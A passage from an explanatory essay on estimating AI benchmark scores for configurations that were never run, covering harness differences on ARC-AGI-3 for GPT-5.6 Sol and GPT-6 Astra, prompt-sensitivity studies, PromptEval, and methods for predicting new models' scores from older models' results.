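The ratio rule would be exactly right if better memory cut the agent's actions by the same proportion on both sets, the agent finished no new levels, and no level reached the cap. Because the score squares efficiency, a 2.88-fold rise would mean about 41% fewer actions. The difference rule would fit if better memory unlocked the same share of additional games in both sets. No similar mechanism justifies the odds rule. Statisticians use odds for the share of successes among many attempts, which this score is not, and here the rule only keeps the estimate between 0 and 100%.

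All three rules also assume that better memory affects scores on both sets alike, which is doubtful. According to the benchmark paper, the semi-private games are much harder than the public ones and deliberately use different mechanics. ARC Prize's testing policy, in a copy from November 2026, says instead that the public games are harder. Sol's scores with the Standard harness, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, fit the paper better. Outsiders can't resolve this by matching games of similar difficulty because the foundation publishes game-by-game results only for the public set, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *ARC-AGI-3*.

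### The rules tried on Astra

In September ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games with both harnesses, at six levels of reasoning effort. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores and the cost of each run.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% ($26,098) | 98.6% ($17,332) | 35.9 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% ($37,317) | 98.4% ($18,147) | 39.1 |
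| High | 54.8% ($40,705) | 99.9% ($18,817) | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% ($48,090) | 98.4% ($19,285) | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% ($38,166) | 98.0% ($21,298) | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% ($49,791) | 96.7% ($23,457) | 61.5 |

These results can be used to test the three rules. If ARC Prize had published only the Standard scores, a reader could have estimated the others by adding Sol's gain to each. The next table compares those estimates with the scores ARC Prize measured.

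| Reasoning effort | Ratio rule | Difference rule | Odds rule | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 181% | 88% | 87% | 98.6% |
| Xhigh | 171% | 84% | 85% | 98.4% |
| High | 158% | 80% | 83% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 111% | 64% | 72% | 98.4% |
| Low | 50% | 43% | 46% | 98.0% |
| None | 101% | 60% | 69% | 96.7% |

The ratio rule gives an impossible score at five of the six effort levels. The other two rules give possible scores, but these are always too low, by about 11 points at max effort and more than 50 at low effort.

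Capping the ratio rule's impossible values at 100% would leave errors of only 0.1 to 3.3 points at five effort levels. These small errors provide little evidence about Sol's gain, since any multiplier above 2.84 would have produced the same five estimates of 100%. At low effort, the rule still misses by 48 points even with the cap.

Predicting Sol's gain from Astra's is a useful check in the other direction, because Sol's scores are far from the ceiling. OpenAI ran Sol at max effort, so the matching gain is Astra's at max effort, from 62.7% to 98.6%. Starting from Sol's 13.3% on the public games, the ratio rule predicts 21%, the difference rule 49% and the odds rule 87%. OpenAI measured 38.3%.

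The most likely reason for the failure is that the two models had different weaknesses. With better memory, Astra finished nearly everything, and at max effort it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, so forgetting had apparently been its main limitation. Sol still scored only 38.3% on the public games with better memory, so something else must also have limited it, perhaps difficulty inferring the rules.

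The test on Astra is harder in one respect than estimating Sol's missing score, because it changes the model, and possibly some details of the harness, as well as the set of games. Its failure therefore doesn't prove that 22% to 33% is wrong for Sol. It does show that this range isn't an error bar, since the range measures only how far apart the three rules' estimates are. For Astra at low effort, the three estimates were within 8 points of each other, but all were about 50 points off.

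### Effort levels that don't line up

Astra has no single gain to carry over to another model, because its improvement ranges from 36 to 80 points depending on the reasoning effort. The effect of effort also depends on the harness, at 45 points with the Standard harness and only about 3 with the Provider Adapter.

The order of the effort levels is also unexpected with the Standard harness. Astra scored 35.2% with no private reasoning and 38.6% at medium effort, but ARC Prize measured 17.5% at low effort. Someone who had skipped the low setting to save money and interpolated between the other two would have guessed about 37%, more than twice the measured score, even though the model, harness and games were the same.

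The foundation's policy is to run each test once, so luck could explain part of this dip, but it's unlikely to explain all of it. For scores between 0 and 100%, the standard error can't exceed the value given by the formula for right-or-wrong questions. With 55 games, that is about 5 points for the low score and 6 for the score without reasoning. The difference of nearly 18 points is more than twice their combined error of 8, and the true error in the difference is probably smaller because both runs used the same games.

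ARC Prize offers no explanation. With effort set to none, Astra can't reason privately, so it may work out its plan in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps. At low effort, it may do that work in private reasoning, which the harness deletes after each action. If so, the effort setting changes both how much the model thinks and how much of its thinking the harness keeps, and only the amount of thinking rises steadily from none to max. Comparing the notes in Astra's replies at the two settings would be a good way to check.

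### A common interface or each provider's own

ARC Prize and OpenAI disagree about which harness gives the proper score. ARC Prize wants to compare models through the same minimal interface, because the benchmark is meant to measure how a model handles tasks that nobody prepared it for, and a harness can include that preparation. Before the launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried these harnesses on the rest of the public set. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another game.

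That is a good argument against harnesses that people design with the games in mind. It applies less clearly to retained reasoning and compaction, which OpenAI developed for its products. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet considers general settings fair if every customer can use them, but considers harnesses made for the benchmark unfair. He concedes that letting each provider use its own settings creates "a potential parity issue", but finds this acceptable if the evaluator reports the settings and the cost.

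OpenAI recommends comparing models with the settings it uses in its products. It trains its models to reason in private messages that stay in the conversation, and ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex keep them there. A test that deletes these messages therefore puts the model in a situation it wasn't trained for and that users of those products don't encounter. Keeping the messages gives a higher score, which benefits OpenAI, but the argument doesn't depend on that.

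The same interface can still favor some models over others. Deleting private reasoning, for example, hurts a model much less if it puts its plans in its visible replies. The Decoder mentions a related complaint that ARC Prize may have used an older type of interface for OpenAI's models, without features that Anthropic's already had. But if every provider uses its own memory system, a higher score may come from better summarizing software rather than a better model.

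In the notation of the first section, ARC Prize wants to measure Y(m, c, T) with the same configuration c for every model, and OpenAI wants to measure Y(m, c_m, T), where c_m is the configuration that the provider of model m recommends. A developer choosing which model to build on should care more about OpenAI's number. Someone who wants to attribute a difference to the trained networks needs to use the same configuration for every model, and can then claim the difference only for that configuration. ARC Prize now reports both numbers, with labels.

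### Why 99.9% against 7.8% was a mismatch

OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, has a table of ARC-AGI-3 scores that lists 99.9% for Astra, 7.8% for Sol and 30.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. According to a footnote, Astra ran with OpenAI's two settings. Sol's score came from the Standard harness. The technology news site TNW traced how the comparison spread without the footnote, including in its own coverage. Its article *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* gives the like-for-like scores as 62.7% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol.

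Of the 92 points between 99.9% and 7.8%, 55 separate the two models under the Standard harness, so Astra is still far ahead in the fair comparison. The other 37 come from giving only Astra the better memory, together with a switch from max to high effort. A reader of the table would credit the new model with all 92 points, even though a customer could have gained some of them by changing two settings on the old one.

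The earlier claim, from July, that Sol beat Opus 5 had the same fault twice, because both the games and the harness differed. Sol's 38.3% came from the public games under OpenAI's harness, while Opus 5's 30.2% was the official score on the semi-private games. The three estimates of Sol's semi-private score range from 22% to 33%, so they don't settle which model would rank higher.

### Sol's missing score, and 99.95% for Opus 5

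A run of Sol with the Provider Adapter on the semi-private games would replace all these estimates, but there is no sign that ARC Prize has done one. *Results*, ARC Prize's overview of scores, still listed GPT-5.6 at 7.78% in a copy from late November 2026. The page doesn't name the harness behind each score, but it lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, a level that Astra reached only with the Provider Adapter, so it would presumably also show a higher score for GPT-5.6 if one existed. The page also lists GPT-6.1 Sol at 96.37%, but that is a newer model with a similar name.

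The overview gives Claude Opus 5 an official score of 30.16%. Strands Agents, which offers an open-source toolkit for building agents, reports 99.95% for the same model in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* and attributes the difference to intelligence that goes unused without a harness.

The post doesn't name the task set, but it mentions 25 games, which is the size of the public set. *Schema* (2026), another paper on a harness for these games, notes that the foundation doesn't release the other two sets for general academic use, so outside teams have little choice but to use the public one. The comparison of 99.95% with 30.16% therefore changes the games as well as the harness. Besides improving the agent's memory, the harness let Opus 5 search a log of the whole game and write and run its own programs, and the agent produced 734 scripts. The harness was also only partly a general-purpose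 product, since Strands built on PRO-LONG, a research harness from a team that had helped ARC Prize test the benchmark before its release.

The foundation warns that a high score on the public games can mean very little, and it has published a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human moves. Nothing suggests that Strands did this, and its tools may well help a lot. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, AI models had solved only six of the 25 public games in July. Opus 5 with the Strands harness finished all 25. Measuring the gain would require comparing the 99.95% score with Opus 5's average under the Standard harness on the same 25 games.

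## Can a score under an untested prompt or setting be estimated?

GPT-5.6 Sol's gain from a new harness was a poor predictor of Astra's, probably because the two models had different weaknesses. It is easier to estimate the same model's score under a new prompt, because an evaluator can run other prompts on that model and measure how much its score changes. Published figures for how much the prompt changes a score range from a few tenths of a point to 76 points.

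### From 76 points to a few tenths

In 2023, Sclar and colleagues tested several open-weight models with prompts that differed only in small details of the template, the fixed text around each question. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports that changing the template shifted accuracy by as much as 76 points on some tasks, and that a template's rank on one model only weakly predicted its rank on another.

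That is the gap between the best and worst template in an extreme case. Maia Polo and colleagues ran 15 open-weight models with 100 templates on MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. For most models, the gap within a single subject averaged around 10 points. The gap over the whole benchmark was fairly small, presumably because a template that lowers scores in one subject raises them in another. Llama-3-70B-Instruct ranked first on the whole benchmark with every template.

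Newer models are still sensitive to prompt changes, though how much depends on the kind of change. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered six multiple-choice benchmarks in ways that shouldn't affect the right answer. For each kind of change, they recorded how far accuracy fell from the original to the altered version on which the model did worst. The table gives the average drop in points for four of their eight models.

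| Model | Typos and spacing inside words or sentences | Extra characters around the prompt | Added personas, emotional phrases or explanations | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 (minimal reasoning) | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

These figures probably overstate the effect of a typical change. Each is the drop to the worst version in its group, and Romanou and colleagues ran every version only once, so some of the drop is due to chance. They also ran GPT-5 with minimal reasoning, whereas Epoch AI found that prompts matter little on simple benchmarks for models that reason before they answer. Still, a single change altered the ranking of the models in 63% of cases.

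*AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), by contrast, found almost no difference between prompts for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. It tested models on 1,037 questions from the American law-school admission test with no special prompt, with an expert persona and with a prescribed format. GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, respectively, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%.

The two results are compatible. The law-school prompts changed the instructions but not the questions, whereas typos damage the text the model has to understand. The law-school scores were also close to 100%, where even a sizeable prompt effect can move the score only a little.

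### Why a prompt effect isn't a fixed number of points

A better prompt can only help on questions the model would otherwise get wrong. At 95%, only 5% of the questions are wrong, so a prompt that adds 8 points at a lower score can't add 8 points there. The log-odds scale is better suited to this. The next table shows the effect of adding 0.4 to the log-odds at four starting scores, assuming all the questions are equally hard.

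| Score with the old prompt | Log-odds | Log-odds plus 0.4 | Score with the new prompt | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.20 | −1.80 | 14% | 4.2 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.40 | 60% | 9.9 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 1.25 | 78% | 7.7 |
| 95% | 2.94 | 3.34 | 97% | 1.6 |

In the table, the same prompt effect moves a score of 70% by almost 8 points but a score of 95% by less than 2. In the law-school result, GPT-5's drop from 98.8% to 98.6% is only two or three questions, but the same shift in log-odds, about 0.16, would lower a score of 70% to about 67%. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* also reports that the prompts were equivalent to within 2 points. With 1,037 questions, a measured fall from 98.8% to 97.8% could still pass that equivalence test, though the same shift in log-odds would lower 70% to 56%. The data therefore fit a small prompt effect, but they can't rule out one that would matter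 on a harder test.

The gain in points also depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. Suppose a model averages 70% because it has a 95% chance on half the questions and a 45% chance on the other half. Adding 0.4 to the log-odds raises these chances to about 97% and 55%, and the average to 76%, instead of the 78% it would reach if every question had started at 70%. If the model is certain to get 70 of 100 questions right and has no chance on the other 30, the gain is zero. Converting a prompt effect into points therefore requires knowing how hard the individual questions are for this model, not just its average score.

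### PromptEval: filling in a grid

Maia Polo and colleagues built PromptEval, a method that estimates the prompt effects and the question difficulties together. The results can be laid out in a grid with a row for each template and a column for each question, where each cell records whether the model answered correctly. With 100 templates and 250 questions, the grid has 25,000 cells. Running all of them would take as much compute as 100 ordinary evaluations, so the evaluator runs only a few, say 500.

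PromptEval chooses cells by repeatedly picking a template with the fewest results so far and pairing it with one of the least-used questions not yet tried with that template. In the example, this gives each template 5 questions and each question 2 templates. A purely random draw would leave some templates with hardly any results.

Five questions are far too few to score a template directly. If template 37 gets 3 of 5 right, its raw score of 60% has a standard error of 22 points, and its five questions may have been unusually hard. PromptEval therefore fits an item response model, a type of model that psychologists developed for school tests. In its usual form it predicts a pupil's chance of success on a question from the pupil's ability and the question's difficulty. Here the template takes the pupil's place:

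P(template i gets question j right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − β_j))

θ_i measures how well template i works for this model, and β_j measures how hard question j is. The log-odds of success are simply θ_i − β_j. For a question with β = 0.4, a template with θ = 1.2 has log-odds of 0.8 and a 69% chance, and a template with θ = 0.8 has a 60% chance. (Putting models in the pupil's place instead is a way to estimate the score of a new model, which raises problems of its own.)

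The software chooses the θ and β values that make the 500 observed results most probable. This is ordinary logistic regression and takes seconds on a laptop. But the example has 350 unknown values and only 500 results, so the estimates would be unreliable. The better versions of PromptEval reduce the number of unknowns by describing each template with a few features, either counts of characters such as colons and line breaks or 25 numbers that a language model computes from the text. θ is then a weighted sum of these features, with the same weights for every template. Templates with similar features get similar θ values, and the evaluator can calculate θ for a template they have never run.

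PromptEval then fills in the empty cells with predicted probabilities:

estimated score = (right answers observed + predicted probabilities for the remaining questions) / number of questions

If template 37's predicted probabilities for its other 245 questions add up to 176, its estimated score is (3 + 176) / 250, or about 72%. The last step is to sort the 100 estimates. The median is the score with a typical prompt. Maia Polo and colleagues suggest reading the 95th percentile as the score an expert prompt writer could achieve, and the 5th as the score a user without that skill might get.

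### How accurate the filled-in grid is

Maia Polo and colleagues tested PromptEval on grids in which they knew every cell, covering three benchmarks and up to 16 models per benchmark, but gave it only 200 to 1,600 cells per task. On MMLU, 200 cells are about 0.8% of the grid for an average subject. That was usually enough to estimate the median accurately, but the 5th and 95th percentiles required more. Overall, they estimated that accurate results require the equivalent of two to four ordinary evaluations.

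A related experiment varied the prompt of a judge, GPT-4o-mini, as it graded four other models. PromptEval was given 2% of the results from 100 judge prompts. Its best version estimated the true win rates with an average error of 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points, compared with 6.5 to 7.7 points for averaging the results available for each prompt.

This error measure sorts the estimated scores and the true scores separately, then compares the lowest with the lowest and so on up to the highest. It doesn't measure whether each estimate belongs to the right prompt. If PromptEval swapped its estimates for templates 12 and 37, its error would be unchanged. The result is good evidence about the range of scores across prompts, but weaker evidence about any particular prompt. In a separate test of finding the best template, PromptEval chose better ones than a rival method did, so its estimates for individual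 prompts are at least useful for picking a good one.

LMentry, one of the three benchmarks, provides some evidence on templates that were never run. It has 226 to 259 templates per task, so when only 200 cells were run, at least 26 templates had no results and their scores had to be estimated entirely from other prompts. PromptEval still usually estimated the range better than plain averaging did, although the version that counts colons and line breaks did poorly on this benchmark.

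PromptEval's main simplification is to assume that a template adds the same amount to the log-odds of a correct answer on every question. Its formula has no term for a prompt that affects questions differently, such as a request for step-by-step working that may help with arithmetic but not with recalling dates. In 2026, Romanou and colleagues found that up to half of the variance in a model's marks came from it answering the same question correctly in one version and incorrectly in another, which suggests that individual cells are hard to predict. That share is an upper limit, because with single runs they couldn't separate the effect of the wording from chance. Errors in single cells partly cancel out in an average over many questions, so PromptEval's estimate of a score on a whole task should be more reliable than its prediction for any one answer.

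### Predicting a score from a written description

PromptEval still needs a few hundred runs. Park, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, tried to predict scores without any. They gave a language model a written description of an evaluation and asked it to predict the score on a scale from 0 to 100. The description covered the task, the source of the data, the metric, signs of difficulty such as the number of answer options, and the prompting method, such as whether the prompt included worked examples. The predictor saw none of the questions but could search earlier papers for results on similar tasks.

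The predictor might recall the published result, so Park and colleagues removed dataset names and numerical results from the descriptions and limited the search to papers from before a cutoff date. They also tested on 1,523 results from papers that appeared in 2025, after the predictors' training data ended. Many of those papers reused older datasets that a predictor might identify from the description, but errors were nearly the same for new datasets. The error was also about the same for papers so recent that search engines hadn't yet indexed them.

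In the February 2026 version, the best predictor, GPT-5, missed by 14.6 points on average, compared with 23.0 for always guessing the average score. When GPT-5 reported high confidence, its average error fell to 9.9 points. On a smaller set that human experts also tried, the experts missed by 19.6 points and GPT-5 by 13.6.

If the prediction is 70, a true score of 55 or 85 would be a typical error. That is accurate enough to help a team decide which of several ideas to pilot first, and a prediction of 95 means a planned benchmark is probably too easy. It isn't accurate enough to choose between two prompts, whose scores may differ by 2 points, or to decide whether a model would pass a threshold of 70% when the prediction is 75.

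Park and colleagues also consider comparisons, such as how scores would change if a multiple-choice benchmark offered 10 or 20 options instead of 5. Predictions from two nearly identical descriptions may err in the same direction, which would make the predicted difference more accurate than either prediction. That seems plausible, but an average error on separate scores can't confirm it. Testing it would require collecting pairs of evaluations that differ in a single setting and checking the predicted differences against the actual ones.

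### Was it this edit, or would any edit have done it?

Estimates of prompt effects often start from an experiment that changes one thing in a prompt and records whether the answers change. These experiments can easily mislead, because merely rewording a prompt can also change the answers. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they kept the gender the same and reworded one sentence, it changed its answer on 14.1%. The difference was not statistically significant, so the 14.9% is not clear evidence of a gender effect.

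Yang and colleagues propose comparing every edit with harmless paraphrases of the same size, because models react more to bigger changes. On one question about clinical cases, paraphrases that altered 5% of the text changed 6% of answers, while those that altered 60% changed 14%. They then applied this comparison to MedPerturb, an earlier study that had reported that Llama models were sensitive to gender and writing style in 100 clinical cases. Only 5 of 120 statistical tests showed an effect larger than that of a paraphrase. All five came from adding exclamations and expressive words, and only on the smaller of two models.

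Repeating the original prompt several times is not a sufficient check, because repetition measures how much answers vary when the wording is fixed, and an edit also changes the wording. In the same data, the edit changed the answers more than repetition did in 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model, but in 12 of those 14 it changed them no more than the paraphrases did.

A check this strict could also hide real effects, so Yang and colleagues tested it on cases where they knew what to expect. When they swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, 87% of one model's answers and 96% of the other's flipped, far more than with paraphrases. The method also detected a real gender bias. Changing a biography from male to female lowered Qwen3-32B's log-odds of calling the person a professor rather than a nurse by about 0.5. But gender swaps flipped only 0.7 percentage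 points more answers than paraphrases did, because the model gave most of its answers such high probability that a shift of 0.5 rarely changed them.

A null result in this framework means that the edit had no more effect than a paraphrase would, though it may still have had some effect. With 100 clinical cases, the test could easily miss a modest effect. A paraphrase can also change the meaning slightly, which makes the threshold for detecting an effect too high.

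The share of answers that change overstates the effect on a benchmark score. If 15 of 100 answers change, 8 from wrong to right and 7 from right to wrong, the score rises by only one point. Before claiming that a new instruction raises the score, an evaluator should compare the gain with the score changes from a few rewordings of the old prompt.

### Predicting the effect of an edit, then running it

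Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, tested how well language models predict the effect of a prompt edit. Their software looks for odd behaviour in a model's responses to real prompts, and a second model proposes edits that might explain it. In one case, Gemma-3-27B misdescribed the range of a small computer function in 26 of 30 responses. After the software renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in 1 of 30.

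Each such experiment yields a claim, for instance that renaming the inputs changes how often the error occurs by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues counted a claim as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and left out cases in between. A predictor then read the original exchange and a description of the edit, and estimated the probability that the claim was true.

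Three leading models predicted whether 1,294 claims about Gemma were true, with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.82. AUROC is the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen true claim than to a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Claude Opus 4.8 predicted correctly for 73% of the edits that mattered and 74% of those that didn't.

This is clearly better than chance, but the test was easier than most practical uses because it excluded medium-sized effects and about half the claims were true. Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 ideas for edits, of which 100 would have a large effect. At the same accuracy, the predictor would pick out 73 of those 100, along with 234 of the 900 that do little, so fewer than one in four of its positive predictions would be correct.

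Three tools that read the model's internal activity didn't improve the predictions. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour, but a different model trained on the same data did just as well. A model's stated reasons can also mislead. When Qwen3-8B had to pick shows from a list of 14, the reason it wrote for choosing *Phineas and Ferb* was that the show was a big hit. But it picked the show in 30 of 30 responses when the show was listed first, and in 4 of 30 when the show was listed last.

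Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that anyone with access to the model can run the edited prompt instead of predicting the result. A complete investigation, with 10 to 15 edits, cost them about $2 in fees for the investigating model. Predictions like these are therefore most useful for deciding which edits to run first.

### Which untested prompts the evidence covers

If the model is still available, estimating its score under a single new prompt is seldom worthwhile. PromptEval takes as much compute as two to four ordinary evaluations, while running the new prompt on every question takes only one. The method is useful when many prompts matter, for example when thousands of users will each word their request differently and there are too many versions to run.

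Even then, the estimate is reliable only if the new prompts resemble the ones in the sample. In Romanou and colleagues' tests, the worst paraphrase lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 0.6 points on average, while the worst set of extra characters around the prompt lowered it by 16.5. Someone who had sampled only paraphrases would have estimated precisely that prompts hardly affect this model's score, and would have been badly wrong about prompts with stray quotation marks or blank lines. Maia Polo and colleagues name the choice of templates as the main open problem of their method.

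The estimates also hold only for the model and tasks that the evaluator sampled. Maia Polo and colleagues checked whether different models do best with the same templates, using a measure of agreement that runs from 0 to 1. Agreement did not exceed about 0.25 in any of the 57 MMLU subjects. For most models, the best templates also changed from one subject to the next. Agreement across subjects was 0.10 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct and at most 0.45 for any model. Knowing which templates do well on law questions is therefore little help in predicting which will do well on chemistry questions, even for the same model.

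The grid could have a row for each value of another setting, such as temperature or time limit, instead of each template. But a single term per row assumes that the setting has the same effect everywhere, and in the experiment by Wiedmann and colleagues, extra time helped some agents and lowered the average score of others. An evaluator can test this assumption by leaving a few rows out of the fit, predicting their scores and then running them in full. If the prediction errors are too large for the decision at hand, the evaluator needs to run the remaining rows too.

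## Can an untested model's score be estimated from other models' results?

PromptEval fills in a grid of prompts and questions for one model. The same idea works for a grid of models and questions, where the incomplete row is a new model that nobody has run on the whole benchmark. The evaluator may have the new model's answers to a few of the questions, its scores on other benchmarks, or only its size and the amount of computation (compute) used to train it. The less direct this evidence is, the more the estimate depends on the new model resembling the old ones.

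### Fifty answers from the new model

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, compared 11 estimation methods on 19 benchmarks, with full results from more than 80 models on each benchmark. In each trial, they treated some models as old and others as new. Each method then estimated a new model's score on the whole benchmark using at most 50 of that model's answers.

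The simplest method picks 50 questions at random and reports the share of right answers. It missed by 4.8 points on average, which is roughly what sampling theory predicts. (For a score of 70%, the standard error with 50 questions is 6.5 points, and the average miss is about 0.8 times that.)

Regression on a random sample also uses the old models' results. It gives each of the 50 sampled questions a weight, chosen so that the weighted sum of an old model's right answers comes close to its score on the whole benchmark. It then applies the same weights to the new model's answers to estimate its full score. When Zhang, Dorner and Hardt split the models into old and new at random, this method reduced the error by 37%, averaged over the benchmarks.

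Some of the other methods choose the 50 questions carefully, for example by grouping questions that the same models tend to get right and running one from each group. This made surprisingly little difference, and even picking the best of 10,000 random samples hardly improved on using the first one.

In a second test, the old models were the weaker half on each benchmark and the new ones were the top 30%. The table gives the average error in percentage points for six of the methods.

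| Method | New models similar to the old, 50 questions | New models all better, 50 questions | New models all better, 200 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of a random sample | 4.8 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Regression on a random sample | 2.9 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Regression on the best of 10,000 samples | 2.7 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Table completion (principal components) | 3.7 | 14.9 | 9.3 |
| Item response model with selected questions | 3.3 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
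| Corrected prediction | 3.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The plain average does as well as before, because it ignores the old models. Regression goes from one of the best methods to one of the worst, with an error almost three times that of the plain average. Only the corrected prediction, explained below, still beats the plain average.

### Why better models break the regression

Using 200 questions instead of 50 cuts the plain average's error by more than half, but it reduces the regression's error only from 13.6 to 11.1 points. Most of the regression's error must therefore be systematic.

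The way regression sets its weights probably explains much of this. If every old model failed a question, that question doesn't distinguish the old models, so its weight is zero and a new model gets no credit for answering it correctly. The method also penalizes large weights, which pulls every estimate towards the old models' average. This reduces the effect of luck in a small sample, but it causes large errors for models far from the average. Suppose the average is 50% and the penalty shrinks each model's distance from it by 40%. A model that scores 60% then gets an estimate of 56%, which is a tolerable error, but a model that scores 85% gets an estimate of 71%.

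Item response models failed much less badly. They describe a stronger model as one with a higher ability, and their formula extends above the range of abilities seen so far. *Zipbench* (2026) found something similar in a milder test, which used the weakest 75% of models to predict the stronger ones. An item response method, tinyBenchmarks, missed by 3.9 points and ZipBench's own method by 3.2, while a linear method, SparseEval, missed by 27.6. So stronger models' scores can sometimes be predicted from weaker models' results, but it matters how much stronger the new models are. Zhang, Dorner and Hardt left out the models between the weaker half and the top 30%, so their new models were further ahead than a company's next release often is.

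Zhang, Dorner and Hardt attribute the failures to low similarity between the new models and the old. Two models are similar in their sense if they get the same questions right more often than chance would produce:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If two models each score 80% and their mistakes are unrelated, they are both right on 64% of questions and both wrong on 4%, so their expected agreement is 68%. If they actually agree on 84%, their similarity is (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.5. A new model's similarity is the average of its similarities to all the old models.

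For nearly every method except the plain average, errors were larger when the new model was less similar to the old ones. For regression on a random sample, the correlation between similarity and error was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks. That threshold is low, so similarity doesn't explain everything, but it is a plausible cause, because the old models' results help only if questions that were hard for them are also hard for the new model.

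The age of the reference models has a comparable effect. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) uses a different method, in which language models judge answers in pairs, to predict the capabilities of models from early 2026. On science tasks, the prediction error was 0.25 with reference models from late 2025, 0.47 with references from early 2025 and 10.39 with references from 2023. In a further test, the error also grew when the predicted models were older than the references. This suggests that the error depends on the distance between the models, whichever of them is better. For a new frontier model, however, the references are always older.

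### Correcting the prediction with the model's own answers

The method that survived, augmented inverse propensity weighting, comes from statistics on missing data. It turns the regression around, so that the examples it learns from are questions instead of models. Using the 50 questions the new model has answered, it learns to predict whether the new model gets a question right from which old models did. It then predicts the result on every question in the benchmark and corrects the average:

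estimate = average prediction on all questions + average of (observed − predicted) on the questions run

Suppose the predictions average 0.70 over the whole benchmark. On the 50 questions the evaluator ran, they average 0.68, but the model scored 0.78. The predictions were 0.10 too low on those questions, so the corrected estimate for the whole benchmark is 0.70 + 0.10 = 0.80.

Zhang, Dorner and Hardt write the formula differently, starting from the observed average. They add to this the average prediction for the remaining questions minus the average prediction for the questions run, with that difference multiplied by the share of the benchmark's questions that were not run. With 1,000 questions, the remaining 950 have an average prediction of about 0.701, so the estimate is 0.78 + 0.95 × (0.701 − 0.68), which is again 0.80. The added term is the old models' contribution. The predictions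 indicate that the 50 questions were slightly harder than the rest, so the estimate is 2 points above the plain average.

The method still works outside the old range because it doesn't need the predictions to be right. If the evaluator picks the questions at random, the average error on those questions is a fair estimate of the average error on all of them. If every prediction is 10 points too low, the method adds 10 points back. If the predictions were useless, say 0.70 for every question, the estimate would be 0.70 + 0.08 = 0.78, which is just the new model's average score on the 50 questions it answered. The old models' results can also come from another harness. That makes the predictions worse, but the estimate is still for the configuration in which the new model answered the questions.

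Using the same 50 answers to train the predictor and measure its error causes a problem. A regression with a free constant term has an average error of exactly zero on the questions it was trained on, so its predictions already include the correction and the added term is zero. The worked example avoids this by assuming that the predictor was not trained on these answers. *CollabEval* (2026) uses a cross-fold procedure, which fits the predictor on some of the answers and measures its error on others. In its tests on five data sets, this gave a lower error than the same predictions without the correction.

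The gains are modest, and how large they are depends on ρ, the correlation between predicted and actual results on single questions. On a large benchmark,

error of the corrected estimate ≈ error of the plain average × √(1 − ρ²)

A correlation of 0.5 reduces the error by 13%. For better models, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt measured a reduction of 12.6% with 50 questions and 2.3% with 200. Doubling the number of questions reduces the error more than the correction does. With 100 questions, the plain average missed the better models' scores by 3.1 points, while the corrected estimate missed them by 4.0 points with 50 questions.

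In Zhang, Dorner and Hardt's results for similar models, regression with 50 questions was off by 2.9 points on average, while the plain average with 100 questions was off by 3.3. These figures don't support their claim that doubling the number of questions would beat every method even among similar models. For a new version of a familiar kind of model, then, using the old results can reduce error more than doubling the sample.

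### Placing a model by what it answers

Marking answers only as right or wrong loses information, because two models that choose the same wrong option are probably more alike than two that choose different wrong options. In *Query-efficient model evaluation using cached responses*, Helm, Johnson and Priebe (2026) use the answers themselves. Their software turns each answer into a list of numbers, which for multiple-choice questions just records the chosen option. It then measures how far apart each pair of models' answers are and places the models in an eight-dimensional space, with similar models close together. A linear regression predicts a model's score on the full evaluation from its position.

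They tested this on up to 95 models, leaving out the new model's family each time, so a Llama model was never used to predict another Llama model. The table shows the average error in points on MedQA (medical exam questions) and MATH (competition math problems). Guessing the other models' average score would miss by 13.1 points on MedQA and 23.4 on MATH.

| Questions run | MedQA, plain average | MedQA, map | MATH, plain average | MATH, map |
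|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.7 | 9.7 | 16.7 | 10.5 |
| 16 | 8.7 | 6.6 | 7.9 | 8.2 |
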